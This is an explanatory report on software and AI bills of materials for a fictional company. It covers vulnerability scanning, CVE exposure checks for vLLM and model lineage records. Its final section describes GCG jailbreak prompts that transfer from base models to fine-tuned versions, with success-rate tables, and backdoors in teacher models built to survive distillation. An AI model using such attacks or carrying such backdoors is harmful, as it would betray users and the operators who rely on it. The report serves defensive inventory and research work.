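The upstream version number (the one the library's own developers assign) isn't enough to tell whether a library still has a known flaw, because Linux distributors often backport fixes, meaning they repair an old version without moving to a newer one. Debian 9, for example, still ships version 1.1.0l of the encryption library OpenSSL, but the package's eleventh revision contains fixes for 25 CVEs. A scanner that reads only the upstream version reports flaws that the distributor has already fixed. Scanners miss real flaws when they ignore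 bundled libraries.

Alexopoulos and colleagues built a tool to work out where each copy of a library came from. Packaging software changes some of a library's labels but not its executable code, so the tool fingerprints that code and looks up the result in a database of old Linux packages. If nothing matches, the tool treats the library as built from its original source and calls the library's own functions to get its version.

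In a test on 217 libraries, the tool identified the origin of 216. Every flaw it then reported was real, and it found 99.5% of the flaws present. With the best of four existing methods, only 32.9% of reported flaws were real. Across all the packages, the tool could identify the origin of 73.4% of the libraries, and 94.9% of those with at least one CVE record. Five of the 50 most commonly bundled libraries contain no version information, so they can't be identified this way.

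Bundled libraries are one kind of "phantom dependency", which is software that a program needs but that is missing from its packaging files, so ordinary scanning tools can't find it. Larson (2025) traces the term to a 2023 report by the company Endor Labs. Another kind would be a video converter that an engineer's set-up script downloads while building a container.

Larson, who works on security for the Python Software Foundation, wrote PEP 770, a standard that lets a package include an SBOM listing the libraries inside it. In 2025, Larson reported in *PEP 770 was accepted in April, what's happened since?* that more than 300 projects had published these lists. That number should grow because auditwheel, the standard tool for copying libraries into wheels, has adopted PEP 770. But Alexopoulos and colleagues found that only about half of the packages that ship other projects' compiled code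 use auditwheel. The rest copy the code with their own scripts, so their developers would have to add the list themselves.

### Old images, private forks and copied code

Version matching can also fail when the inventory is complete but describes something other than the running software. Engineers start containers from a stored template called a container image. If an Ostrey engineer updates the package list in the source code, existing images and running containers keep their old packages. A scanner that reads the source code will show the new version while customers' questions still go to the old one. The team should therefore take the version from the running container.

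A private fork is a company's own modified copy of an open-source program. If the company's engineers have renamed the fork, a scanner can't match it to the original program's known flaws. The scanner can also raise a false alarm if they have fixed a flaw without changing the version number.

Code that developers copy from one public project to another causes the same problem on a larger scale. In November 2025 the company Oligo Security published research on a group of flaws that it called ShadowMQ, in several popular programs for running models. These programs often spread work over several machines, which exchange messages through a library called ZeroMQ. In the affected programs, a machine accepted messages from the network without checking who had sent them. It then decoded them with pickle, a Python format that can run code as it loads. Anyone who could reach that connection might be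 able to take over the machine. (Model files can also contain pickle data, which raises separate questions about scanning files.)

Oligo Security first found the unsafe decoding pattern in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024 and then traced it through other projects. SGLang, a program for serving models, has a file that contains the same unsafe decoding and opens with the words "Adapted from vLLM", which is another model-serving program. The Hacker News (2025) also traced the group of flaws back to the Meta record.

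| Program | CVE record | What its developers did |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 (October 2024) | Replaced pickle with a safer format |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 (May 2025) | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default |
| NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 (May 2025) | Added a check that messages are authentic |
| Modular's Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 (June 2025) | Replaced pickle with a safer format |
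| SGLang | None | Made incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research project | None | Had not fixed it when Oligo Security published |

Each copy of the code needed its own CVE record. In May 2025, a scanner could alert a company running vLLM to the problem, but a company running SGLang could still have received no alert, even with a perfect inventory and a current scanner. It could have found the flaw by searching the program's source code for the unsafe function, which takes a few minutes once someone knows what to look for. Oligo Security sells a product that monitors running programs for this behaviour, so it has an interest in pointing out the limits of version matching, but the copied files are public, so others can compare them.

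### How much do SBOM generators disagree?

Companies usually create an SBOM with a generator, which reads a project's files and lists the components. For Python projects, the result depends heavily on which files the generator reads. Developers usually keep a requirements file, which lists the packages the project uses directly and often allows a range of versions. Some package managers also produce a lock file, which records the exact version of every package, including the ones that other packages need.

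*On the Correctness of Metadata-based SBOM Generation* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested four popular generators on 7,876 open-source projects, 535 of them in Python. Most pairs of generators produced very different lists of dependencies for the same project. Of the Python projects, 93% had no lock file, and only 46% of the entries in requirements files specified an exact version. Two of the generators, Trivy and Syft, silently dropped entries without an exact version.

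Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025), in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, ran Trivy and Syft on OpenAI's gym, a library for training models by reward. Gym's requirements file lists 15 packages, and each tool found five of them. After the researchers created a lock file for gym, both tools found the same 32 packages.

The researchers saw the same improvement across a large set of projects in four programming languages. With lock files, Trivy and Syft agreed completely and found everything the files listed. But only 23 of the 243 Python projects already had a lock file, and the researchers' scripts could create one for 42 of the other 220. The researchers also treated the lock file as the correct answer. A lock file doesn't list libraries bundled inside a wheel, so both tools could miss one and still score 100%.

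In *The Impact of SBOM Generators on Vulnerability Assessment in Python* (2024), Benedetti, Cofano and colleagues studied how these errors affect a scan. They ran five generators on 1,000 Python packages and scanned each resulting SBOM with Grype. For comparison, they installed every package and used a separate tool to list the known flaws in what pip had installed. In the table, precision is the share of reported flaws that were real, and recall is the share of real flaws the scan reported. Both are averages over packages.

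| Generator | Precision | Recall | False alarms | Missed flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cdxgen | 17% | 21% | 978 | 5 |
| ORT | 16% | 20% | 449 | 10 |
| Syft | 12% | 16% | 926 | 21 |
| Trivy | 12% | 14% | 893 | 21 |
| GitHub's generator | 6% | 8% | 2,793 | 29 |
| The researchers' own, built into pip | 81% | 80% | 47 | 3 |

The recall figures are hard to reconcile with the small numbers of missed flaws, possibly because of how the averages treat packages with few or no flaws. The false alarms are easier to interpret. On average, 75% of the packages listed in the SBOMs were never installed, because the generators read files that pip doesn't use. The researchers' own generator avoids this by following the steps of a real installation. The comparison favours it somewhat, since the researchers also used pip to produce the list of correct answers.

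*Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of SBOM tools for JavaScript and Rust, links some of the disagreement between generators to ambiguities in the SBOM specifications. For Ostrey, the safest starting point is probably a list of the packages installed in the running container, with a separate check for bundled libraries.

### Checking the support assistant for CVE-2026-22778

On 2 February 2026 the developers of vLLM disclosed CVE-2026-22778, which has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. It combines two flaws. Error messages from vLLM could reveal where data sat in the server's memory, and a video decoder that vLLM uses could write data outside the space reserved for it. An attacker could use the two flaws together to run commands on the server by getting it to process a malicious video.

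Suppose Ostrey's support assistant runs on vLLM 0.11.2 in a container, and its model reads only text. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026) reproduces the developers' advisory, which gives the conditions that make a deployment vulnerable.

| Condition | Vulnerable if | Where Ostrey can look |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM version | 0.8.3 or later, but before 0.14.1 | The packages in the running container |
| OpenCV, the library vLLM uses to open videos | 4.x, with its bundled copy of FFmpeg | The same place |
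| FFmpeg, which decodes the videos | 5.1.x, inside the OpenCV wheel | The files inside the wheel |
| Model being served | Accepts video | The server's settings and the model's documentation |

The team first needs to know whether the component is present. A scanner should find vLLM if someone has installed it with pip, but the video decoder is harder to find. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778*, the attack depends on an older flaw, CVE-2025-9951. MITRE's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025), a record dated 9 September 2025, lists only FFmpeg, in versions below 8.0, as affected. The decoder flaw was public for almost five months, but a scanner comparing that record with Ostrey's Python packages would have found OpenCV and vLLM and no FFmpeg, because the decoder was inside the OpenCV wheel. Updating the server's own copy of FFmpeg would not have changed the copy in the wheel.

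A team that knows where its copy of vLLM came from can easily check whether its version is affected. Version 0.11.2 is in the affected range. A scanner's result may still depend on its data source, because GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) dates from 2 February but the entry in the Python community's database dates from 29 June.

Suppose Ostrey had used one of Red Hat's ready-made vLLM images instead. According to the NVD, Red Hat identifies its repaired images by build number, such as 1772160593, and not by vLLM's version. The number appears to be a time in seconds, which would date that build to late February 2026. The numbers for the repaired builds of version 3.3 of Red Hat's AI Inference Server correspond to late June. So if two customers had each installed the latest Red Hat image in March, one on version 3.2 and the other on 3.3, one could have been exposed and the other not.

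A scanner can also raise a false alarm about FFmpeg. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025) shows that Ubuntu fixed the flaw for its 24.04 release in a build still numbered 6.1.1, so a scanner that treats every version below 8.0 as affected would wrongly flag that build. The same rule gives the right answer for the 22.04 and 20.04 releases, which Ubuntu chose not to fix because the repair would have required too many changes.

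Next the team checks whether an attacker can reach the flaw. According to the Ostrey advisory, "Deployments not serving a video model are not affected." The assistant's model reads only text, so the assistant isn't exposed, even though a version scanner will report the flaw as critical.

The team should check what the model can accept, not just how Ostrey uses it. If the base model also accepts video, someone might send one straight to vLLM even if the chat page has only a text box. The team would then have to find out who can connect to the server. By default vLLM doesn't require a password, and according to the advisory, turning on its API key (a secret code that callers must supply) doesn't prevent the attack.

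The last question is whether the attack would work in this deployment. The advisory describes vLLM's default configuration as vulnerable when serving a video model, so the attack doesn't depend on unusual settings. Red Hat lists no workaround that meets its standards for ease of use and stability. If Ostrey served a video model, its team would have little reason to investigate further before installing 0.14.1 or a later version.

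For now, the team can update vLLM on its normal schedule, but it should still update, because an engineer could later switch the assistant to a model that accepts customers' videos of broken lawnmowers. The server would then be exposed even though its vLLM version hadn't changed. The team also needs to check every other copy of vLLM it has, such as one on which a developer has been trying out a video model.

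### Separating exposures from false alarms

A company can't investigate every match this carefully. Zhou and colleagues examined 113 alerts from Grype and Trivy across 16 open-source projects and confirmed only nine. Nearly all the alerts were false, mostly because the projects contained a vulnerable package but never used the vulnerable part. In one Ruby project, ten alerts came from a large library of which the project used only a small, unaffected part.

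Reachability analysis tries to remove such alerts automatically by tracing which functions a program can call. When Zhou and colleagues kept only the alerts whose vulnerable functions appeared in the project's code, the number of alerts fell from 113 to 42. All nine confirmed flaws were among the 42, so 33 false alarms remained. They also built an automatic version for the Go language, which cut 121 alerts in 12 projects to 31. It worked because Go's vulnerability database lists the affected functions in a machine-readable form. For most other languages, that information is written in prose or missing.

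These results show how many alerts the method removes, but they are weaker evidence that it keeps every real alert. When the researchers checked alerts by hand, they also looked mainly for uses of the vulnerable function, so they could easily have missed the same calls the analysis missed. They also left out programs that choose which code to load while running, as ML servers often do, for example to suit the model they are serving.

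Reachability analysis also requires identifying which copy of a library a program contains. In the scppin example, Alexopoulos and colleagues could trace a complete chain of calls to the flawed function in libxml2, but the chain is the same whether or not that copy has the fix. They combined call tracing with their method for identifying copies and searched the 100,000 most popular Python packages for ten known flaws. They found 39 packages that bundled a vulnerable library in their latest version and 312 others whose code could reach one. By the time of their paper, developers had fixed 54 of the cases the team had reported.

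For Ostrey's assistant, call tracing alone would probably give the wrong answer. The vLLM code that opens videos can call the decoder no matter which model an engineer has loaded, so the alert would remain. Whether the assistant is exposed depends on a setting that someone has to look up.

A supplier can also tell customers which alerts to ignore by issuing a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement, which is a standard type of machine-readable statement. It gives a CVE number, a product and a status: affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. A "not affected" statement should include a reason, such as that the product never runs the vulnerable code. Some scanners can read these statements and hide the matching alerts.

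The VEX format is widely used. In August 2026 CIRCL's database held 291,310 VEX records. In one sample record, Red Hat marked 19 products as affected by a flaw and seven as not affected. Red Hat also publishes VEX records for ML software, including *vllm* (2026), which covers a later flaw that lets an attacker overload vLLM with video frames.

Zhou and colleagues point out that VEX only communicates a conclusion. Someone at the supplier still has to do the analysis, and a scanner that accepts the statement cannot check it. They didn't measure how often such statements are wrong.

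VEX statements also normally describe a product as its supplier ships it. The developers of vLLM could not declare version 0.11.2 "not affected" by CVE-2026-22778, because some customers serve video models. Ostrey could write its own statement to silence the alert on its assistant, citing its text-only model as the reason. If an engineer later changed the model, the statement could become false while the alert stayed hidden. The team would need to attach the statement to that model and review it whenever the model changes.

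Network probes send a harmless request to a server and examine its reply. They don't need an inventory, so they are good at finding servers that nobody has recorded. Oligo Security found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet by searching for the bytes that begin every ZeroMQ connection. A match shows only that a program uses ZeroMQ. The program may decode its messages safely, so a person still needs to identify the program and its version for each match.

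A probe can test for a flaw more directly if the flaw leaves a visible sign. For CVE-2026-22778, the sign is a memory address in an error message. Ostrey's team could look for one in its server's logs or past replies without sending anything potentially harmful. Finding an address would suggest that the server still has the leak, which is half of the problem, but it would not show that the model accepts video or that the decoder is vulnerable. If nobody had ever triggered that error, the absence of an address would mean little.

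## Can a bill of materials show which models and datasets are in use?

Ostrey's team now knows which version of vLLM serves its support assistant, but its list of packages doesn't show which model vLLM has loaded or what data that model was trained on. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) should record both. When someone announces an attack on a model, or finds planted examples in a public dataset, the team could then search its inventory for systems that contain that model or one trained on that dataset.

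### What the inventory has to record

The inventory has to identify each model exactly. A name isn't enough, because a publisher can replace the files behind it and other people can upload copies under similar names. A version number helps, but a hash identifies the exact file. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters the file. If Ostrey's copy of a model has the same hash as the copy that researchers attacked, the two files are identical.

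Hashes don't show which model another model was trained from, though. When Ostrey trains a model further, the weights change and so does the hash, and nobody can work out the old hash from the new one. So the record has to name the base model, the base model's record has to name its parent, and so on back to a model trained from scratch.

The inventory must also list the datasets from every stage of that chain. A dataset's hash identifies only an exact copy. If an engineer takes 2,000 pictures from a public collection of 50,000 and shrinks them, none of the new files will match the originals, so the record should also give the source of the pictures. Each model's record also has to name the system that runs it, because the team has to protect that system.

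Here is a short record for the support assistant. Its base model, Fennel-7B, and the publisher, Larkfield, are as fictional as Ostrey.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Support assistant |
| Model identifier | ostrey/support-assistant |
| Version | 3.2, in use since 14 September 2026 |
| Hash of the weights | 7c1e…a94b |
| Base model | larkfield/fennel-7b, version 1.1, hash b03d…6f20 |
| Datasets Ostrey used | Customer conversations, January 2024 to June 2026, hash 51fa…08ce |
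| Parent of the base model | Unknown |
| Datasets behind the base model | Unknown |
| Input the model accepts | Text |
| Software | vLLM 0.11.2, OpenCV with its bundled copy of FFmpeg |

If the jailbreak in the news targets Fennel-7B, the team searches for every system whose model is Fennel-7B or descends from it. The support assistant's own identifier doesn't match the one in the announcement, but the search tool follows the link to its base model, finds Fennel-7B and returns the assistant. The team still has to find out whether the jailbreak works after Ostrey's further training, but it knows within seconds which system to look at.

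A month later, other researchers find a backdoor in an older model, Sorrel-7B. Larkfield made Fennel-7B by training Sorrel-7B further, but never mentioned this in its documentation. The team runs the same search for Sorrel-7B. The tool goes from the assistant to Fennel-7B, finds no parent listed and returns nothing, although the assistant descends from Sorrel-7B.

An empty result like this looks the same as a reliable "no". A better tool would report that the chain stops at Fennel-7B, so that the team knows the flaw may still be present. A search for a poisoned dataset would stop at the same point, because Larkfield hasn't listed its training data either. The team would then have to infer the ancestry another way, such as by comparing the two models' weights.

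Even a complete record lists only the parts of a system. In *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond*, Nathanson, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe how the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory designed an AIBOM and tried it on its internal platform for language models. They concluded that such a list can't show how the parts interact to make an attack possible. Ostrey sees the record mainly as a way to decide which systems to investigate.

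### The G7's minimum elements

Governments have begun to agree on what these records should contain. On 12 May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published minimum elements for an "SBOM for AI", its name for an AIBOM. Cybersecurity agencies from all seven countries wrote the document with the European Commission, and the Italian and German agencies led the work. ANSSI, the French agency, announced it the next day in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), which describes the document as guidance on what people can reasonably expect from such a record.

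The document has 50 elements in seven groups, or "clusters".

| Cluster | Elements | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The record itself, such as its author, date and signature |
| System level properties | 9 | The AI system as a whole, its components and the flow of data between them |
| Models | 13 | Each model's identity, origin, training and limitations |
| Datasets properties | 10 | Each dataset's identity, source, content and sensitivity |
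| Infrastructure | 2 | Software and hardware needed to run the system |
| Security properties | 4 | Protective measures, certifications and links to known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results and operating measures such as uptime |

The elements that matter most for checking exposure are in the clusters on models and datasets. Every model should have at least one identifier, preferably of a common kind that a tool can look up, such as a CPE name or a package URL (PURL). If a model has several, the author should include them all. The author should also include a hash of the weights or other model files and name the method used to compute it. For datasets, the provenance element covers where the data came from, who created the dataset, and how they collected, processed and labelled it.

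Lineage, such as the model that another was fine-tuned or distilled from, has no element of its own. It belongs in the model's description, along with capabilities and known limitations. Ostrey's first search worked because a separate field held the base model's exact identifier. If Ostrey had written "a tuned version of Fennel" in the description instead, a search for "larkfield/fennel-7b" could have missed it.

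The metadata cluster has a more suitable place to record that one model is derived from another. Its element for relationships between components covers a component that is "largely derived from" another. However, the definition refers to software components, and it is unclear whether authors will use it for models.

Another useful element records the kinds of input a model accepts. If it had been filled in correctly, Ostrey's team could have started checking for the vLLM flaw by searching for every system with a model that accepts video.

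The element for known vulnerabilities may help less than its name suggests. It links to databases or repositories with information about flaws in the model or system, and the only example is a static link to the supplier's security page. A person can follow that link to the right place, but it doesn't include anything a scanner could match.

ANSSI's announcement calls the elements "minimum requirements", but the document states that they are not mandatory and create no requirements, standards or legislation. Some countries may already have laws that cover parts of the list. The list is expected to be revised as the technology changes. An AI system's level of autonomy, which would help people judge how much damage a compromise could do, was considered but not included as a separate element.

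An author who can't find a model's version should mark it as unknown, and should do the same for the hash if they can't access the file. The elements for lineage and dataset provenance have no such instruction. An author who doesn't know a model's parent might leave it out, and a reader could then mistake the model for one trained from scratch.

The working group writes that an SBOM for AI "by itself is not sufficient" to improve security along the supply chain. Organisations also have to connect it to vulnerability scanners, security advisories and similar tools. For attacks on what a model has learned, there is often no public record to connect it to.

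### The general SBOM elements and the two formats

The G7 elements add to those for ordinary software, which changed two months later. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), published on 29 July with 17 partner agencies, replaces a list from 2021. It applies to all software, including AI, but adds no AI elements and refers readers to the G7 document for anything specific to AI.

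Some of the changes would also help with models. Each component should now have a hash, and when required information is missing, the author should state whether it is unknown or deliberately withheld. This matters to Ostrey because Larkfield can answer a question about information it has withheld, but perhaps not about information it never had.

The July document also requires an SBOM to cover all components, including the components of components, while the 2021 version required only the top level of a program's dependencies. CISA explains that if a newly reported flaw is in a component that the SBOM doesn't list, the reader should be able to conclude that the flaw does not affect them. Ostrey needed to be able to draw that conclusion reliably when it searched for Sorrel-7B.

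The rule doesn't carry over well to models. Authors may leave out files that aren't code, which some may take to include model weights. The July document also defines a dependency as a component that another component needs in order to operate. Ostrey's support assistant has its own weights, so it would keep running if Ostrey deleted its copy of Fennel-7B. Under this definition, a model's ancestor is therefore not a dependency, even though the descendant may have inherited its flaws.

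The minimum elements specify what to record, and a data format sets how to write it so that programs can read it. CISA names two widely used formats. SPDX comes from a Linux Foundation project, and CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026) reports that CycloneDX added fields for models and datasets in version 1.5, in June 2023. SPDX added them in version 3.0, released in April 2024.

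*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how the SPDX group chose its fields. More than 90 people took part over about three years, and the group kept 36 of 103 candidate fields. Of these, 20 describe models and 18 describe datasets, so two presumably describe both. Only five of the model fields and six of the dataset fields are compulsory, because the group prioritized adoption over completeness and required only what most projects were likely to have already. A record can therefore be valid SPDX and still leave out most of what the format allows.

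Researchers disagree about how well the formats suit AI. In October 2025, Nathanson and colleagues compared both with their own list of security checks. SPDX 3.0 matched well on a model's identity and test results, but they found little overlap with CycloneDX, which they considered still centred on software components. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) extends CycloneDX with fields for a model's hash and the source of its training data. Either format could probably hold Ostrey's sample record, but finding out what to write in it is harder.

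### How much do publishers disclose?

Most organisations would fill in the entries for a base model from its public documentation. On Hugging Face, this is usually a model card, a page that describes the model, its data and its limitations. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) measured how much of an AIBOM this documentation can supply.

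They collected data on all 2,942,466 public models on Hugging Face and kept those with more than 100 downloads, about 3% of the total. OWASP's AIBOM generator then produced a CycloneDX record for each of the 97,940 remaining models from its public page and files. The researchers also used the generator's scoring method, which divides the fields into five categories. In each category, the tool works out the share of fields that are present and multiplies it by the points available:

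category score = (fields present ÷ fields in the category) × points available

It adds the five scores and reduces the total by 10% if two or three critical fields are missing, or by 20% if four or more are. It takes off a further 5% if five or more important fields are missing. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

| Category | Points available | Average share filled | Average points |
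|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.0 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% | 8.0 |
| Basic facts about the model | 20 | 81.75% | 16.4 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 5.9 |
| External links | 10 | 68.02% | 6.8 |

The averages add up to about 57 points. The mean final score was 54.31 out of 100, so most records probably lost 5% for missing important fields. Scores ranged only from 46.60 to 68.70. They could hardly have been much lower, because the generator can fill in required fields such as the record's format and serial number for any model.

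Only 38,542 of the records, or 39.35%, listed any datasets. Among models that generate text, like the one behind Ostrey's assistant, the share was 37.5%. Records listed datasets for 65% of the models whose pages linked to a research paper, compared with 35% of the rest. If researchers found that someone had poisoned a public dataset, searching these records for its name could not rule out its use in the roughly 60% of models with no datasets listed.

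The score counts filled fields, so it doesn't measure whether the entries are true or useful. A publisher who used twenty datasets and names only one gets full credit for that field, as does a publisher who names the wrong one. Erfan and colleagues found that nearly every record had a description of the model, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

The generator may also have missed information that publishers did provide. None of the records had an entry for intended use, which model cards often include, and the researchers acknowledge that how the tool extracts information affects the results. They also report no count for the base-model field. A record could therefore score well and still not help Ostrey find Sorrel-7B, even though Hugging Face has base-model information for some models and the researchers collected it.

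Nathanson and colleagues had similar trouble when they completed an AIBOM by hand for Meta's Llama 3.3 models. Many of their questions required information that Meta had not published or that outsiders could not verify. They recommended accepting "Undisclosed by publisher" as an answer and recording the source of each entry, along with how confident the author is in it. In Ostrey's record, that would separate the hash of the weights, which the team can compute itself, from anything copied from Larkfield's page.

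### Records signed during training

The training system can produce a stronger kind of record by listing the files that went in and the files that came out, and adding a digital signature. Anyone with the signer's public key can check who signed the record and whether it has changed since.

Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) built a platform that works this way, which they describe in *AIBoMGen*. An engineer uploads a dataset, a model and the training settings, but cannot run any code of their own. The platform trains the model in an isolated container, then puts hashes of the inputs and outputs in a signed CycloneDX record, together with details of the software environment. Someone who later receives the model can compute its hash and compare it with the one in the record.

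This took about 0.4 seconds per job in the researchers' tests, whether training lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes. The larger drawback is that engineers can use only the methods the platform supports, which are classification and regression (predicting a number) with the ML library TensorFlow, on images and tables. An engineer who could run arbitrary code might falsify the record, so the researchers would have to check and add any other method before engineers could use it.

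Ostrey's image classifier would fit within these limits. If the engineer who has since left had trained it on such a platform, the team would at least have the hash of the training set, which they could use to check whether a surviving archive of photos was the one used for training. The hash still might not reveal that some of the photos came from a public collection, because mixing them with Ostrey's own photos would produce a new hash. The platform also doesn't check the data for poisoning, so a poisoned dataset in a valid format would still get a correct signature.

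AIBoMGen covers a single training job, and linking several records into a full lineage is future work. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) centres on this linking. Each step, such as cleaning the data or fine-tuning, produces a signed record that includes the hash of the previous step's record, so a checker can follow the hashes back to the earliest record in the chain. The records go into a log that people can add to but can't alter unnoticed.

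Atlas runs each step in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine and can provide signed evidence of which program is running. A company can therefore rent computers from a provider it doesn't fully trust. In preliminary tests, which only covered fine-tuning fairly small language models, training took less than 8% longer. The hardware evidence doesn't yet fully cover graphics processors, which do most of the computation in training large models. Spoczynski and colleagues work at Intel, which makes the hardware their prototype depends on.

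*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) focuses on linking the parts of a system. It describes a way to sign and connect the training data, training code, weights, settings and the software that runs the finished model. If a library used in training were found to have a flaw, a team could trace it to the training code and then to every model that code had produced. An ordinary SBOM for a running server would probably not list that library, because the server no longer needs it.

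Safronov and colleagues say their system helps against poisoned data, but a hash can detect only changes made to a dataset after signing, not poison that was already there. They acknowledge that "trusted" in their sense does not mean secure. They leave two problems for later work: how to withdraw a signature after someone discovers that a dataset was bad, and how to sign datasets of a million gigabytes or more. For very large datasets they suggest signing a sample of the blocks, which takes less computation but could miss a change in the other blocks.

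| Kind of record | What it proves | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from published documentation | What the publisher stated | Little, if a tool fills it in | Whether the statements are true or complete |
| AIBoMGen | Which files went into and came out of one training job | A fixed training method | Whether the data were sound, and the history of any base model |
| Atlas | A chain of steps, with hardware evidence for each | Special processors and up to 8% more training time | Steps before the chain began, and some work on graphics processors |
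| TAIBOM | That signed data, code, weights and running system belong together | Signing every part, with no timings reported | Whether the signed parts were safe |

All three systems have to be in place before training starts, so they can't prove anything about the past of an existing model. Ostrey could sign a record of its own fine-tuning from now on, showing which copy of Fennel-7B it used and which customer conversations it added. But the chain of records would still begin with a model of unknown ancestry unless Larkfield had signed its own steps. A signed chain can reliably rule out the use of a model or dataset only if it reaches back to the start.

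### Trade secrets and upkeep

Developers often object that listing their training data would reveal trade secrets, and some data may also be private or subject to copyright claims. But a record can refer to data without revealing them. Atlas lets developers encrypt their files and control who sees them, while others can still check the hashes and signatures. The format designed by Radanliev and colleagues for research on sensitive data, such as health records, includes a reference to each dataset and its conditions of access.

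This reply works better for private data than for public data. The hash of a secret file reveals nothing useful, but anyone can download a public dataset, compute its hash and look for it in the record. Ostrey's team wants to do this when a public dataset turns out to be poisoned, while a developer worried about a copyright claim wants to prevent it. The July rules let an author withhold an entry if the record notes the omission, but readers may then treat the record as incomplete. A customer might have to ask the developer whether it used a particular dataset.

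The other common objection is that records take work to keep up to date. Under the July rules, every new version of a program should have its own SBOM, and companies may retrain a model far more often than they change suppliers. Nathanson and colleagues found that filling in AIBOMs by hand was unsustainable at scale.

Software can help fill in the parts of a bill of materials that it can observe. Vandendriessche and colleagues generated the record during training, which is why producing it took less than a second. Radanliev and colleagues tested software that inspects an analysis while it runs, using a model that predicts cancer outcomes in a simulated research environment. They reported a 63% reduction in manual oversight. Such software can record the libraries and model files in use, but it can't discover a parent model that Larkfield never mentioned.

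Ostrey has only three ML systems, so its team could maintain the records by hand. The greater risk is that an engineer swaps the assistant's model and forgets to update the record. A small check in the start-up script would catch this, including a switch to a model that accepts video, by hashing the weights and stopping if no record has the same hash.

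## Does a flaw in one model carry over to models built from it?

When researchers publish a jailbreak against Fennel-7B, Ostrey's team can search its inventory and find within seconds that the support assistant is built on that model. The search is useful only if models built on Fennel-7B are more likely than other models to share its weaknesses. Experiments suggest that they usually are, but the share of attacks that still work on the derived model has ranged from under a tenth to almost nine tenths, depending on the attack and the models.

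### What happens to a weakness when someone changes the model

Fine-tuning adjusts the base model's weights to reduce errors on new examples. The adjustments are usually small and mostly affect behaviour that the new examples involve. Ostrey trained its assistant on customers' conversations, and few customers would have tried a jailbreak, so the training did little to make the model resist one. Some developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the base weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones.

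Quantisation saves memory by storing each weight less precisely, and it leaves the model nearly the same. In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) measured a similarity of 0.998 between a compressed copy of Mistral-7B and the original, where 1 means a perfect match. An unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003.

Merging combines the weights of several models, usually as a weighted average. A merged model could inherit a weakness from any of its parents, although the other parents' weights may dilute it.

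In distillation, a new model (the student) learns from the outputs of an existing one (the teacher) and receives none of its weights. A weakness should pass to the student only if it affects the outputs that the student learns from, so the student should not learn a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the queries sent to the teacher. But an attacker can design a backdoor to survive distillation. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025), researchers planted such backdoors in teachers based on Llama 2 and Llama 3. These teachers scored about as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks, so a developer comparing scores would have had no reason to avoid them.

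Many models described as distilled are open-weight models trained further on answers from a stronger model. They may inherit weaknesses from the original open-weight model through its weights and from the stronger model through the training data, so an inventory should name both.

Some evidence suggests that the part of a model that handles refusals survives most of these changes. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to identify a model's family from patterns of internal activity associated with refusing a request. The method picked the right one of six families for all 76 derived models tested, including merged and quantised ones. The patterns of independently trained models had almost nothing in common. The experiment included no attacks, but it suggests why a way around one model's refusals might also work on models derived from it.

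### How often jailbreaks carry over

Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *One Leak Away* by fine-tuning each of eight open-weight chat models on five ordinary datasets covering general instructions, programming and school mathematics, with one pass through each dataset. Without an attack, the fine-tuned models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, as the base models did.

Next they used GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of characters to add to a request so that a model will comply. They ran it on the base model and tried the resulting prompts on its five fine-tuned versions. For comparison, they also ran it directly on the fine-tuned models. The last column shows their own stronger attack. They ran it on the base model too, but it favours prompts that resemble those known to carry over to other fine-tuned versions. All figures are averages over the five fine-tuned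 models.

| Base model | GCG run on the base model | GCG run on the fine-tuned model | Stronger attack run on the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 24.4% | 47.4% | 69.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 9.4% | 29.6% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.4% | 34.8% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 17.2% | 43.8% | 89.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 17.8% | 48.4% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.0% | 59.0% | 86.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 24.4% | 65.0% | 67.2% |
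| Baichuan2 7B | 39.6% | 70.2% | 85.6% |

With GCG, an attacker who had only the base model succeeded between a third and a little over half as often as one who had the fine-tuned model. With the stronger attack, an attacker who had only the base model succeeded more often than a GCG attacker who had the fine-tuned model.

Tan and colleagues counted a transferred prompt as a success only if it worked on both the base model and the model built from it, and they divided by all the prompts they had made. A rate of 25% could mean that half the prompts worked on the base model and half of those carried over, or that a quarter worked on the base model and all of those carried over. An announcement usually gives only the success rate on the base model, which isn't enough to work out how many prompts will carry over.

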